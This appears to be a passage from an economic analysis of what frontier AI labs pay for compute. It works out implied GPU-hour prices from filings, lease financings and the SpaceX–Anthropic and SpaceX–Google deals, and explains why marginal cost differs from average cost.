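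Frontier labs can pay far more or far less than the index prices. The rough conversion from contracts per megawatt gave $2.30 to $4.45 an hour for a GB300 on a five-year deal. The December index readings for the older B200 were one and a half to four times as high. By contrast, SpaceX's short-notice rentals of Blackwell chips cost about $11 an hour after the November price cut, more than any of the four readings. A forecaster can't estimate a lab's price by applying a standard bulk discount to an index, because the length of the commitment may matter more than the size of the order.

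Even people close to the market can mix up the prices of short and long contracts. On October 21, 2026, Jensen Huang put the yearly revenue from a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at $40 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that this figure matches the price of three- to six-month contracts. An investor who applied it to a data center with a five-year tenant would overestimate the data center's income at least twofold.

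The largest contracts don't appear in the indices, mainly because neither party has to report them and both have reasons not to. A neocloud that gave one lab a low price doesn't want the next lab to know, and the lab may not want competitors to learn what its compute costs. The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that private agreements "carry the majority of economic value", so the indices probably miss most of the market by value.

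Disclosure would solve only part of the problem. A contract for 100 megawatts may come with its own network, a large advance payment and a guarantee from a company with a better credit rating, all of which affect the hourly price. Such deals are also too rare to support a daily index. If two labs sign contracts in a quarter, one for three years with a guarantor and the other for five years without one, the average of their prices describes neither contract. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, there is no rental price to report.

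Surveys can reach some of this hidden market. SemiAnalysis has collected prices since 2023 for contracts of up to five years, including for the GB200 and GB300 systems that frontier labs use. But the company sells those figures, and its public B200 index contains no survey data. Researchers without a subscription have to work out the biggest buyers' prices from company filings and other public records (see "What filings and public records reveal about private prices").

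## What filings and public records reveal about private prices

A frontier lab's suppliers often have to publish part of their deals with it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counts 999 filings with the US securities regulator that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them written by Anthropic.

The biggest deals are the hardest to find in company filings. Google's and Amazon's filings include their agreements with Anthropic only in much larger totals, while SpaceX and the data center developer TeraWulf described theirs separately. A CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion appears in a press release but in none of the company's filings. Outsiders can therefore study contracts mostly from smaller sellers, whose prices may differ from those of hyperscalers.

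### From a payment to an hourly price

An implied price takes one division:

> implied price = disclosed payment / (number of accelerators × hours available)

The formula counts all available hours because a customer with reserved capacity pays for idle hours too. To be comparable, an owner's hourly cost should also be spread over all available hours. With 70% of hours in use, $1.76 per busy hour is $1.23 per available hour.

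Many contracts give electric power instead of a number of chips. A price per gigawatt converts like this:

> price per GPU-hour = price per gigawatt per year × kilowatts per GPU / (1,000,000 × 8,760)

A price of $1 billion per gigawatt per year equals 11.4 cents an hour for each kilowatt. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 480 GB300s per megawatt, each GPU needs 2.1 kW, so $10 billion per gigawatt per year is about $2.40 per GPU-hour.

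The power counted for each GPU has to include its share of the power drawn by everything around it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an AI data center draws roughly twice the combined maximum power of its chips. Dividing a site's total power by the chip's rating alone therefore gives about twice the true number of chips and half the true price per chip.

### Four deals

The neocloud IREN announced a contract with Microsoft in November 2025 and published unusually full terms, including what it would pay for the equipment. Forkast gives the price, length and power of Anthropic's contract with Volta Infra, a start-up that will supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes Anthropic's commitment to Amazon.

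Outsiders can estimate an average compute price for OpenAI as a whole. Its 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of this went to Microsoft. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed data center power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

| Deal | Disclosed or reported | Assumption | Implied price |
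|---|---|---|---|
| IREN and Microsoft | $9.7 billion, five years, 200 MW, GB300 | 77,000–96,000 GPUs | $2.30–2.90 per GPU-hour |
| Volta and Anthropic | $10 billion, six years, 133 MW, Vera Rubin | 2.1–3.2 kW per GPU | $3.00–4.60 per GPU-hour |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $17 billion in 2025 | 0.85–1.7 million H100-equivalents on average over the year | $1.15–2.30 per H100-equivalent hour |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Over $100 billion, ten years, up to 5 GW | All 5 GW from the first day | $2 billion per gigawatt per year |

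The Amazon figure can't be a real price, because buildings and operation alone cost over $2 billion per gigawatt per year by the estimates used below for the TPU lease, which would leave nothing for the chips. The figure is too low because it divides a minimum payment of $100 billion by a maximum capacity of 5 GW. Presumably, much of that capacity will arrive late in the ten years, or Anthropic will pay far more than the minimum.

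OpenAI's range is wide mainly because its capacity grew during 2025. The $17 billion figure also has errors in opposite directions. It includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which isn't a payment for compute, and leaves out OpenAI's compute from other suppliers.

IREN's contract is the most informative of the four because it can be checked against the seller's costs. IREN agreed to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion. Repaying that over five years at the 9.33% interest in Feng and Stiller's example takes $1.5 billion a year. Buildings and operation for 200 MW add a little under $0.5 billion a year. Microsoft pays about $1.9 billion a year, so the contract roughly covers IREN's costs if the chips are worthless at the end. Any profit would have to come from the chips' remaining value after five years, or from borrowing and building more cheaply than this calculation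 assumes.

### What distorts an implied price

Each entry in the next table describes an outsider who takes the headline numbers at face value.

| Complication | Effect on the implied price | Size in a simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown chip count or mix | Too high or too low | 20% fewer chips than assumed means a price 25% higher |
| Gradual ramp-up | Too low | If capacity arrives evenly over the first of five years, the true price is 11% higher |
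| Bundled power, storage and staff | Too high as a price for the chips alone | Buildings and operation are about a quarter of IREN's estimated costs |
| Prepayment | Too low | A fifth paid at the start of a five-year contract adds about 5%, at 9% interest |
| Cloud credits | Too high, if the total includes them | $1 billion of credits in a $10 billion deal means a price 10% lower |
| Shares given or sold as part of the deal | Too high or too low | Depends on what the shares are worth |

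Some contracts adjust for the ramp-up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) mentions a reduced fee for May and June 2026, while SpaceX was bringing capacity online. Other contracts start a separate five-year term for each batch of chips, which removes the distortion. The headline total rarely shows which method applies.

When a compute seller buys shares in its customer, the price of compute is harder to work out, because it depends on an opinion of what the customer was worth. In the same agreement as the $100 billion commitment, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if the company met commercial milestones. If Amazon pays a fair price for its shares, the investment doesn't change the price of compute. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion and 10% of that is overpayment, Anthropic in effect gets $2.5 billion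 back, a 2.5% discount on the compute.

Suppliers also lend their customers the money to pay them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026. Anthropic can pay the quarterly rent on chips it leases from Broadcom with up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter rather than paid in cash. After three years, $100 of rent becomes a debt of $131. An outsider who looked only at Anthropic's cash payments would miss the cost of these chips.

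### What Nvidia's revenue shows about purchase prices

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but seldom the number of chips it sold. In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, its data center revenue was $107.6 billion. According to secwatch.observer, $60.1 billion of that came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other clouds, industry and enterprises.

Computing hardware made up 80–85% of this revenue in recent years, and networking the rest. If that still holds, Nvidia earned about $89 billion from computing hardware in the quarter. That could be 2.2 million GPUs at $40,000 each or 1.8 million at $50,000. Without a GPU count for each group of customers, the revenue split by customer doesn't show whether hyperscalers paid less per chip.

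Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its chip sales database estimates the number of chips sold. Epoch AI divides a chip company's quarterly revenue among its chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by a price taken from press reports and analysts. A researcher who divides the database's total cost by its number of chips therefore just gets back the price that Epoch AI started with.

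Shipment figures from Nvidia's Jensen Huang provide an independent test of Epoch AI's model. They amount to 3 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China by October 2025, while the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, those 2.54 million chips brought in about $100 billion, or $40,000 each. If that revenue and Huang's count are both right, the average price was closer to $34,000. Epoch AI suggests its prices may be slightly too high, but it could also have assigned too little revenue to Blackwell or missed sales of cheaper versions.

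Epoch AI's allocation gives Hopper revenue of about $126 billion, compared with Huang's rounded $100 billion. Sales of server parts may explain some of the gap. An average purchase price for a whole generation of Nvidia chips is probably accurate to within about 20%, and Epoch AI is more confident about Nvidia than about any other company.

Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals for chip counts span a factor of about two, and the total costs have no intervals at all. Errors can be large, as they were for Amazon's chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2 to 3 million by the end of 2025, based partly on satellite images of two data centers. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the cut from the central estimate of 2.5 million. Dividing Amazon's spending by the old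 figure would have underestimated the price per chip by 44%.

The mix of chips can affect the estimated price of compute more than the number of chips does. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model in January 2026, its estimates of the number of chips and their total cost rose by only 5% and 3%, but its estimate of their computing capacity rose by 36% because more of them were newer versions. The implied price per unit of computing capacity fell by about a quarter.

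Public purchases sometimes give a clearer figure. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, contains about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips. Its public cost implies a price of $6,000 to $7,500 per chip, according to You and colleagues. They also cite a report that Microsoft pays about $10,000 for the MI300X, the bottom of a $10,000–15,000 range for all buyers.

### The TPU lease

In June 2026 several outlets reported a financing of about $36 billion to supply Anthropic with TPUs. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The final debt was $34.5 billion. 董 reports in *标杆“芯片融资”交易* that an arm of the investment firm Apollo also put in $0.8 billion and became the owner, which brings the total to $35.3 billion.

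A cloud contract combines chips, building, power, staff and profit into one price. The lease separates the hardware from the rest and shows how much capital it needs, for how long and at what interest rate. The ramp-up is also less of a problem, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. According to Epoch AI, the $35.3 billion pays for more than one gigawatt of TPU systems.

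The rent isn't public, but it has to cover most of the debt. The blended interest rate is about 6% if US government bonds yield about 4%. Repaying $35.3 billion at that rate over five years takes $8.4 billion a year.

Anthropic also needs data centers to house the racks. Five projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers for it, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The yearly building cost in the table is this last figure multiplied by 0.13, the factor Epoch AI uses for buildings. The operating cost of $0.9 billion a year is also Epoch AI's.

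The number of TPUs is the weakest assumption. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google covered up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, so a gigawatt likely supports at most about one million TPUs.

| Cost of one gigawatt | Per year | Per hour with 1,000,000 TPUs | Per hour with 700,000 TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU racks, repaid in full over five years | $8.4 billion | $0.96 | $1.37 |
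| Building | $1.4 billion | $0.16 | $0.23 |
| Operation | $0.9 billion | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Total | $10.7 billion | $1.22 | $1.75 |

The true rent could be lower, because the lenders also count on the chips' value after the lease ends. If selling the chips repaid 20% of the money, the rent would fall by about 14 cents an hour in the case with one million TPUs. The true rent could also be higher, because the building debt doesn't cover the whole cost of construction and the companies in between take a profit.

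If the leased chips are Ironwoods, which are nearly as fast as a GB200, Anthropic is paying well below the $2.30 to $4.45 an hour implied by five-year contracts for the GB300. It still seems to pay much more than Google does. With one million chips, the lease costs $35,300 per TPU, about three times the $12,000 that Google pays for an Ironwood. Racks and networking account for part of the difference, and the rest is probably the suppliers' margin, though nobody outside the deal can tell how much each contributes.

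Broadcom's guarantee covers up to $29 billion of the debt and is worth at most 2.75 percentage points of interest to lenders. Lenders without it earn that much more, partly because they are also repaid last.

Later disclosures are less useful. Anthropic attached a chip lease to its prospectus but blacked out the price per pod, a connected group of chips. American rules let companies withhold information that they treat as confidential and not material. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by June 30 but that had not yet started. Dividing that total by a number of chips would not give a meaningful price per chip, because Anthropic's commitments include both five-year chip leases and 20-year power arrangements.

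Some totals also leave out interest. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the rent on a group of five-year leases as $125.2 billion, excluding interest. At 6% interest, the payments would total about $149 billion.

When the price is roughly known, the same method can estimate a quantity. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes a second company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If the hardware costs as much per gigawatt as in the first deal, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 times as much capacity. Higher memory prices would reduce that amount.

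### Bracketing a price that nobody has disclosed

Many contracts lack the public figures needed to calculate an hourly price, but a forecaster can still set limits on it. The bulk price should fall between the seller's own hourly cost, which it must cover if it expects to stay in business, and the posted price, since a large customer shouldn't pay more than that.

One-year H100 contracts provide a way to test estimates of private prices, because SemiAnalysis's survey shows what customers actually paid. An owner who bought servers at hyperscaler prices has a cost of about $1.35 per available hour, including energy. In January 2026 the middle of the on-demand range was $2.60. The geometric mean of those figures (the square root of their product) is $1.87, close to the survey's midpoint of about $1.78. Using the hyperscalers' list price of $10.08 as the upper limit instead gives $3.69, more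 than twice the survey's midpoint. The upper limit should therefore come from the kind of seller that signs such contracts. One close match doesn't prove that the geometric mean is the right choice, and in practice the whole range is safer to use than its middle.

In a shortage, the upper limit on contract prices is the first to fail. On-demand H100s had sold out by March 2026, so their last posted price no longer limited what anyone would pay for a contract. SpaceX's rent for Blackwell chips was $15.50 an hour before its November cut, far above the $9.32 median for on-demand B300s.

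The lower limit also rises in a shortage, because new hardware costs more. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, but The Information cites an estimate by Huang of as much as $50 billion. At $50 billion, the owner's yearly cost would rise from $8.5 billion to about $10.9 billion, or 28% more per GPU-hour.

In a glut, rents can fall below the lower limit, towards the cost of electricity and upkeep alone. The sudden excess of supply in November 2026 could push some contracts that low. A supplier that owns shares in its customer may charge less than cost even in normal times, since it can earn the money back on the shares.

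The delays below are examples from 2025 and 2026, except where a source has a regular schedule.

| Public source | Price it reveals | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud price lists | Posted hourly price, the upper limit for a bulk price in normal times | None |
| Neocloud announcements and filings | Implied price, if they give the payment, length, and chips or power | Usually days after signing |
| Nvidia's quarterly results | Revenue and gross margin, but no price per chip | 23 days after the quarter ended |
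| Executives' statements on units sold | Average purchase price for a whole generation of chips | Irregular, sometimes years after the first sales |
| Epoch AI's chip sales database | Estimated purchase price by chip, from analysts and the press | About seven weeks from Amazon's Trainium2 disclosure to the revised estimate |
| Financing of chip leases | Capital cost per gigawatt, interest and length of lease | Little, since the terms came out before most of the racks arrived |
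| A lab's stock market prospectus | Total compute spending and commitments, with unit prices blacked out | Almost seven months for Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom |
| A lab's yearly accounts | Average cost of compute, if its capacity is known | About six months for OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the press |
| Public supercomputer budgets | Bulk price per chip | The budget can be public years before the chips arrive |

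## What one more hour of compute costs a frontier lab

Filings can show roughly what a frontier lab pays for compute on average. But a lab deciding whether to make its next training run larger needs to know the marginal cost, which depends on how far ahead the lab can adjust its supply.

### Days, months and years

A lab can't add chips within a few days, and it pays almost the same for its contracts and servers however it uses the chips it has. The cost of using an hour of compute for training is therefore its opportunity cost, the serving revenue or research that the lab gives up.

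A sensible lab takes an extra hour for a training run from the least valuable work it can interrupt. If an experiment is worth $3 per GPU-hour and serving customers brings in $6, the run should displace the experiment, and the hour costs $3. As the run grows, it displaces more valuable experiments, until the next hour has to come from serving customers. A lab that divides its compute well therefore gets about the same value from its last hour of research as from its last hour of serving, and that value is the marginal cost of an hour of compute.

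Lost revenue is easier to measure than lost research, but it can also be hard to see. A lab loses revenue immediately when it turns away a business that pays by the token, but when it tightens usage limits on subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee, the loss comes later, if they cancel. Anthropic was limiting its customers' usage in early 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described "aggressive rate caps" and a shift to usage-based pricing.

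The cost also varies with the time of day. Anthropic set stricter usage limits at peak hours for some users of its coding tool, which suggests that it had more compute to spare at other times. Small experiments can run cheaply then, but a large training run needs its chips around the clock, including at peak hours.

Within a few months, the lab can rent more capacity if a large cluster is available. The marginal cost is then the price of extra bulk capacity on a short contract, because a lab shouldn't keep giving up $6 of revenue if it can rent a replacement hour for $4.

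Over two years or more, the lab can build a data center or sign a contract long enough for a supplier to build one. The marginal cost then covers everything the new capacity requires, including chips, buildings, power, financing and the supplier's profit.

A lab can also be partly committed, because it can commit to different parts of its compute at different times. Anthropic plans to secure data center space early and order accelerators once it knows what it needs. After it has committed to the space, the added cost of another hour includes only the accelerators and their operation.

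Suppose a lab wants to make the 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example 10% larger, which takes another 7 million H100-hours. The prices below are invented.

| When the lab decides | What the extra hours cost it | In a shortage | In a glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days ahead | Revenue or research given up, or only electricity if chips are idle | $6 an hour, $42 million in total | $0.15 an hour, $1 million in total |
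| Months ahead | Rent for short-term bulk capacity | $4 an hour, $28 million in total | $1 an hour, $7 million in total |
| Years ahead | Full cost of new capacity | $2 an hour, $14 million in total | $2 an hour, $14 million in total |

If the larger run is worth $20 million to the lab, it is worth planning years ahead. In a shortage, that isn't enough to justify renting chips at the last minute, and turning customers away would cost even more. In a glut, the order of these costs reverses, and the lab should go ahead even if it thinks of the run only a few days beforehand. The lab's average cost could be $2.50 an hour in both cases, so the lab can't use the average to decide.

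### The agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic

The best-documented purchase of short-term capacity is Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (May 2026) announced that the company would use all the compute at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. Anthropic expected to gain over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts within the month, and it doubled some customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement.

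SpaceX published the price two weeks later in its stock market prospectus. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramps up. Either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

At the full rate, the payments would come to about $45 billion, but Anthropic had committed to far less. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the final prospectus of June 12 allowed notice of termination only after the first three months. Anthropic could therefore leave after about six months, having paid at most $7.5 billion. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the deal a 180-day lease.

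In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk also wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back". He added that the companies might renew at a lower, equal or higher price. With such a short notice period, either side can ask for a new price when the market moves. The agreement is closer to a series of short rentals than to a three-year contract, so its price belongs in the middle row of the table.

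By late September, the agreement had grown to a maximum value of $84.5 billion, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The version published in October raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice of termination until January 2027 under one of the two agreements and March 2027 under the other.

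### Why $7.78 is too high

*Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival* (Harmon, 2026) calculates a price of $7.78 per GPU-hour by dividing $1.25 billion by 220,000 GPUs and the 730 hours in a month. This is more than three times the one-year H100 contract price in March 2026. Harmon interprets the difference as the premium for guaranteed capacity at a very large scale.

The division leaves out the GPUs at Colossus 2, although Anthropic's $1.25 billion also pays for capacity there. The June prospectus gives about 325,000 GPUs for the two sites together, which lowers the implied price to $5.27 per GPU-hour.

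The GPUs also differ in speed. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists H100s, H200s and GB200s at Colossus 1, and reports that Anthropic would add GB200s at Colossus 2 during June. At peak, a GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 or H200. SpaceX has not published how many of each Anthropic rents, so the table shows two possible mixes. Both assume that the extra 105,000 chips are all GB200s.

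| Assumption | Implied price per hour |
|---|---|
| 220,000 GPUs | $7.78 per GPU |
| 325,000 GPUs | $5.27 per GPU |
| 325,000 GPUs, of which 105,000 are GB200s | $3.55 per H100-equivalent |
| 325,000 GPUs, of which 145,000 are GB200s | $3.16 per H100-equivalent |

The last row assumes that 40,000 of the chips at Colossus 1 are GB200s, a number Harmon uses as an example. The resulting price is less than half the original $7.78 and 30–50% above SemiAnalysis's April midpoint of $2.40 for a one-year H100 contract. That premium is plausible for a very large cluster available within weeks and on a shorter commitment.

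The capacity that Anthropic added later probably cost more. Parekh reports that in November SemiAnalysis put SpaceX's bulk price for Blackwell chips at $10 to $12 an hour and named Anthropic and Google among the customers paying about that much. At $11 an hour, a Blackwell GPU costs about $4.40 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, the increase of roughly $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 230,000 more GPUs, if the price of the first 325,000 stayed the same. Neither company has confirmed that number.

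Anthropic announced the Colossus capacity as a way to serve its Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, and The Deep Dive reports that most of it would go to inference (running finished models for users). The rent may therefore not directly measure the cost of training, although Harmon describes Colossus as "purpose-built" for frontier training runs.

SpaceX's own experience also makes training an unlikely main use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for its model, Grok. The links to two other campuses over ten miles away were too slow, the network equipment was aging, and the site mixed several generations of chips. These problems matter less for inference, because each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips that doesn't have to wait for the others.

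The rent can still determine what training costs Anthropic. Suppose the company moves customers onto SpaceX's chips and trains on the better-connected chips this frees. Each extra hour of training then requires another hour of rented capacity, even if no training happens in Memphis. Once every customer who can use the rented chips has moved to them, the cost of another hour of training is again the value of whatever it displaces.

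### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, 2026 shows what happens to a lab's accounts when it buys a lot of short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, compare its third quarter with the second:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
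| Compute per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half the total. It wrote that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and that this was the main reason its margin fell. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

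SpaceX probably supplied most of the short-term compute. It earned $5.03 billion from an unnamed customer in the same quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the hourly premium it pays for short-term compute. If short-term compute costs $4 per H100-equivalent hour and the rest costs $2, the half of the compute budget spent on short-term compute would buy only a third of the hours. The average cost would be about $2.70 per hour, but an extra hour at the short-term price would cost $4. An outsider who divided the total bill by the total hours would therefore underestimate the marginal cost by a third.

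Contracts signed before a shortage are one cause of such a gap, since they keep the average price down when new prices rise. This effect can't last long for Anthropic. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so contracts at least a year old cover at most about a quarter of the current bill. The price gap between short and long contracts can last longer because it doesn't depend on when Anthropic signed them.

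A very large customer also raises the price by buying more. For example, a lab renewing contracts for 400,000 GPUs at $4 an hour might ask for 50,000 more. If the extra demand raises the price of all 450,000 to $4.20, the lab's bill rises from $1.60 million to $1.89 million an hour. Each added GPU-hour then costs the lab $5.80, compared with the contract price of $4.20. The effect is smaller when fixed-price contracts cover most of the lab's capacity, and it is negligible for a smaller developer.

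Marginal cost can also fall below the average. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If many left, Anthropic would still owe the money, so its average cost per hour of compute used would rise. But it could use the idle chips for training at almost no extra cost.

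These commitments totaled about $895 billion in the November filing, mostly for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. About $214 billion of the $895 billion may never become due, because it belongs to arrangements that can still be canceled or that depend on conditions such as a supplier getting finance or permits. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $214 billion by the end of September 2027.

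Anthropic intends to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, comes online. The five-year TPU lease suggests how much it could save. The lease costs an estimated $1.22 to $1.75 per TPU-hour, or about $0.50 to $0.75 per H100-equivalent hour if the chips are Ironwoods. Anthropic's implied prices at SpaceX, from $3.16 to about $4.40, are at least four times as high.

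That comparison probably overstates the saving, because the lease estimate leaves out some construction costs and suppliers' profits, and moving software to TPUs takes work. But even if the TPUs' true cost were twice the estimate, the long-term capacity would still be much cheaper. Anthropic paid more for SpaceX's chips because it could use them in 2026.

### The H200s that Anthropic gave up

In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that SpaceX was looking for new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, about 23% below the going rate of $6.53.

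A cluster of this size could do the 10^26 FLOP run in about two months, so the decision looks odd for a company that had recently been short of compute. One explanation is that newer chips do more work per dollar. At $11 an hour, a Blackwell GPU can do what an H200 does in an hour at peak speed for $4.40, which is less than $5.

That explanation is less convincing for inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on peak arithmetic speed. A GB200's memory is only about 1.7 times as fast as an H200's, so by this measure a GB200 would have to cost less than about $8.30 an hour to be better value than an H200 at $5. The fast links inside a GB200 rack bring further savings for large models, but the amount saved depends on the model.

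Anthropic may also have expected its long-term capacity to arrive in time. It expected to pay about $70 billion towards its commitments in the year to September 2027, nearly twice its annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. With that much capacity on the way, it would make sense to drop older chips at short-term prices first.

If SpaceX offered Anthropic the same $5 price, the refusal implies that Anthropic expected an extra H200-hour in early 2027 to be worth less than $5. But the renewal offer isn't public and could have been higher. The refusal also doesn't show what an hour was worth to Anthropic in November, when it still had the chips and was about to receive more from SpaceX.

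The episode shows how quickly short-term prices can change. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could "easily" find other customers for the capacity Anthropic used. Less than six months later, it was offering part of that capacity at a discount. The summer's short-term price would probably be too high an estimate of marginal cost in 2027.

### Google as owner, landlord and tenant

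Google trains its own models on TPUs and also rents TPUs to other companies. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood TPU costs about 44% less to own than a GB200. If so, the earlier GB200 figures imply that an Ironwood costs about $1.40 to $1.80 per busy hour. Google DeepMind could use this range to calculate the average cost of a training run.

But when a Google Cloud customer is waiting for the same chip, training on it costs Google the rent that customer would have paid, minus any extra cost of serving them. Such customers exist. Parekh reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $111 billion of commitments to Google Cloud alone. If no customer wants the chip, an extra hour of training costs little more than the electricity.

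The posted TPU rent isn't the right measure of this opportunity cost. To rent out another 100,000 chips, Google might have to lower its price for everyone. Renting to Anthropic also strengthens a competitor, although Google shares in Anthropic's gains as a part owner. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", so Google may value an hour of compute for its own models above the rent Anthropic would pay.

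Google also became a tenant in June 2026. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029 for compute to help meet demand. The deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs with their processors, memory and other components, according to the filing quoted in SmokingJoe's forum post *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (2026). The full rate started in October 2026, and after the end of that year either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

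The implied price is $11.46 per GPU-hour, six to eight times the estimated hourly cost of owning an Ironwood TPU. The deal shows that a company with some of the cheapest chips in the industry will pay a short-term market price when it can't get enough of its own capacity in time. It doesn't show that an extra hour of training costs Google DeepMind $11.46, because GPUs and TPUs aren't perfect substitutes. A Google Cloud customer whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs can't easily move to TPUs.

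SpaceX, which owns its chips, faces the same choice. Harmon cites anonymous industry sources who estimated that the company was using about 11% of Colossus 1 before Anthropic began renting chips there. While the other chips were idle, using one to train Grok cost SpaceX almost nothing beyond electricity. Once Anthropic was willing to pay about $5.27 an hour for a chip, using it for Grok cost SpaceX about that much in lost rent each hour, though the chips and their purchase price hadn't changed.

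### When the supplier invests in its customer

Several of Anthropic's suppliers own part of the company. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion before it promised up to $25 billion more in April 2026. Microsoft's $5 billion investment came with a commitment by Anthropic to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Smaller labs have similar links. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes a contract under which the start-up Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month. Nvidia is an investor in Reflection and also makes SpaceX's chips.

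An investment in a lab lowers the lab's marginal cost of compute only if the lab gets more money or a lower price by using more compute. If a supplier pays $5 billion for shares in a lab and charges it $3 per GPU-hour, the next hour still costs the lab $3, because the lab keeps the $5 billion whether or not it uses that hour.

A spending commitment has a clearer effect on marginal cost. If Anthropic were on course to use only $25 billion of its $30 billion Azure commitment, another Azure hour would cost it nothing, because Anthropic would owe the full $30 billion anyway. If it were on course to spend more than $30 billion, another hour would cost the full price. A lab can therefore have a marginal cost of zero at one supplier while paying short-term market rates at another, at least until it can move work between them.

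The supplier's stake might also lead it to charge less, but probably not much less. Suppose a supplier owns 10% of a lab and could rent a chip to somebody else for $4 an hour, while the lab would gain $6 from using the chip for that hour. If the supplier charges the lab $3.78, the lab makes a profit of $2.22, and the supplier's share of that profit is $0.22. The supplier still gets $4 in total, so in this example a 10% stake justifies a discount of only about 6%. A larger discount would need another reason, such as a long commitment or the value of having a well-known lab use the supplier's chips.

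Loans from suppliers mainly affect what a lab can do years later. Besides Broadcom's $42 billion, Forlini reports up to $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Such loans can let a lab sign for new capacity it could not otherwise finance, and so buy less compute at short-term prices later.

### Ownership cost or market rent

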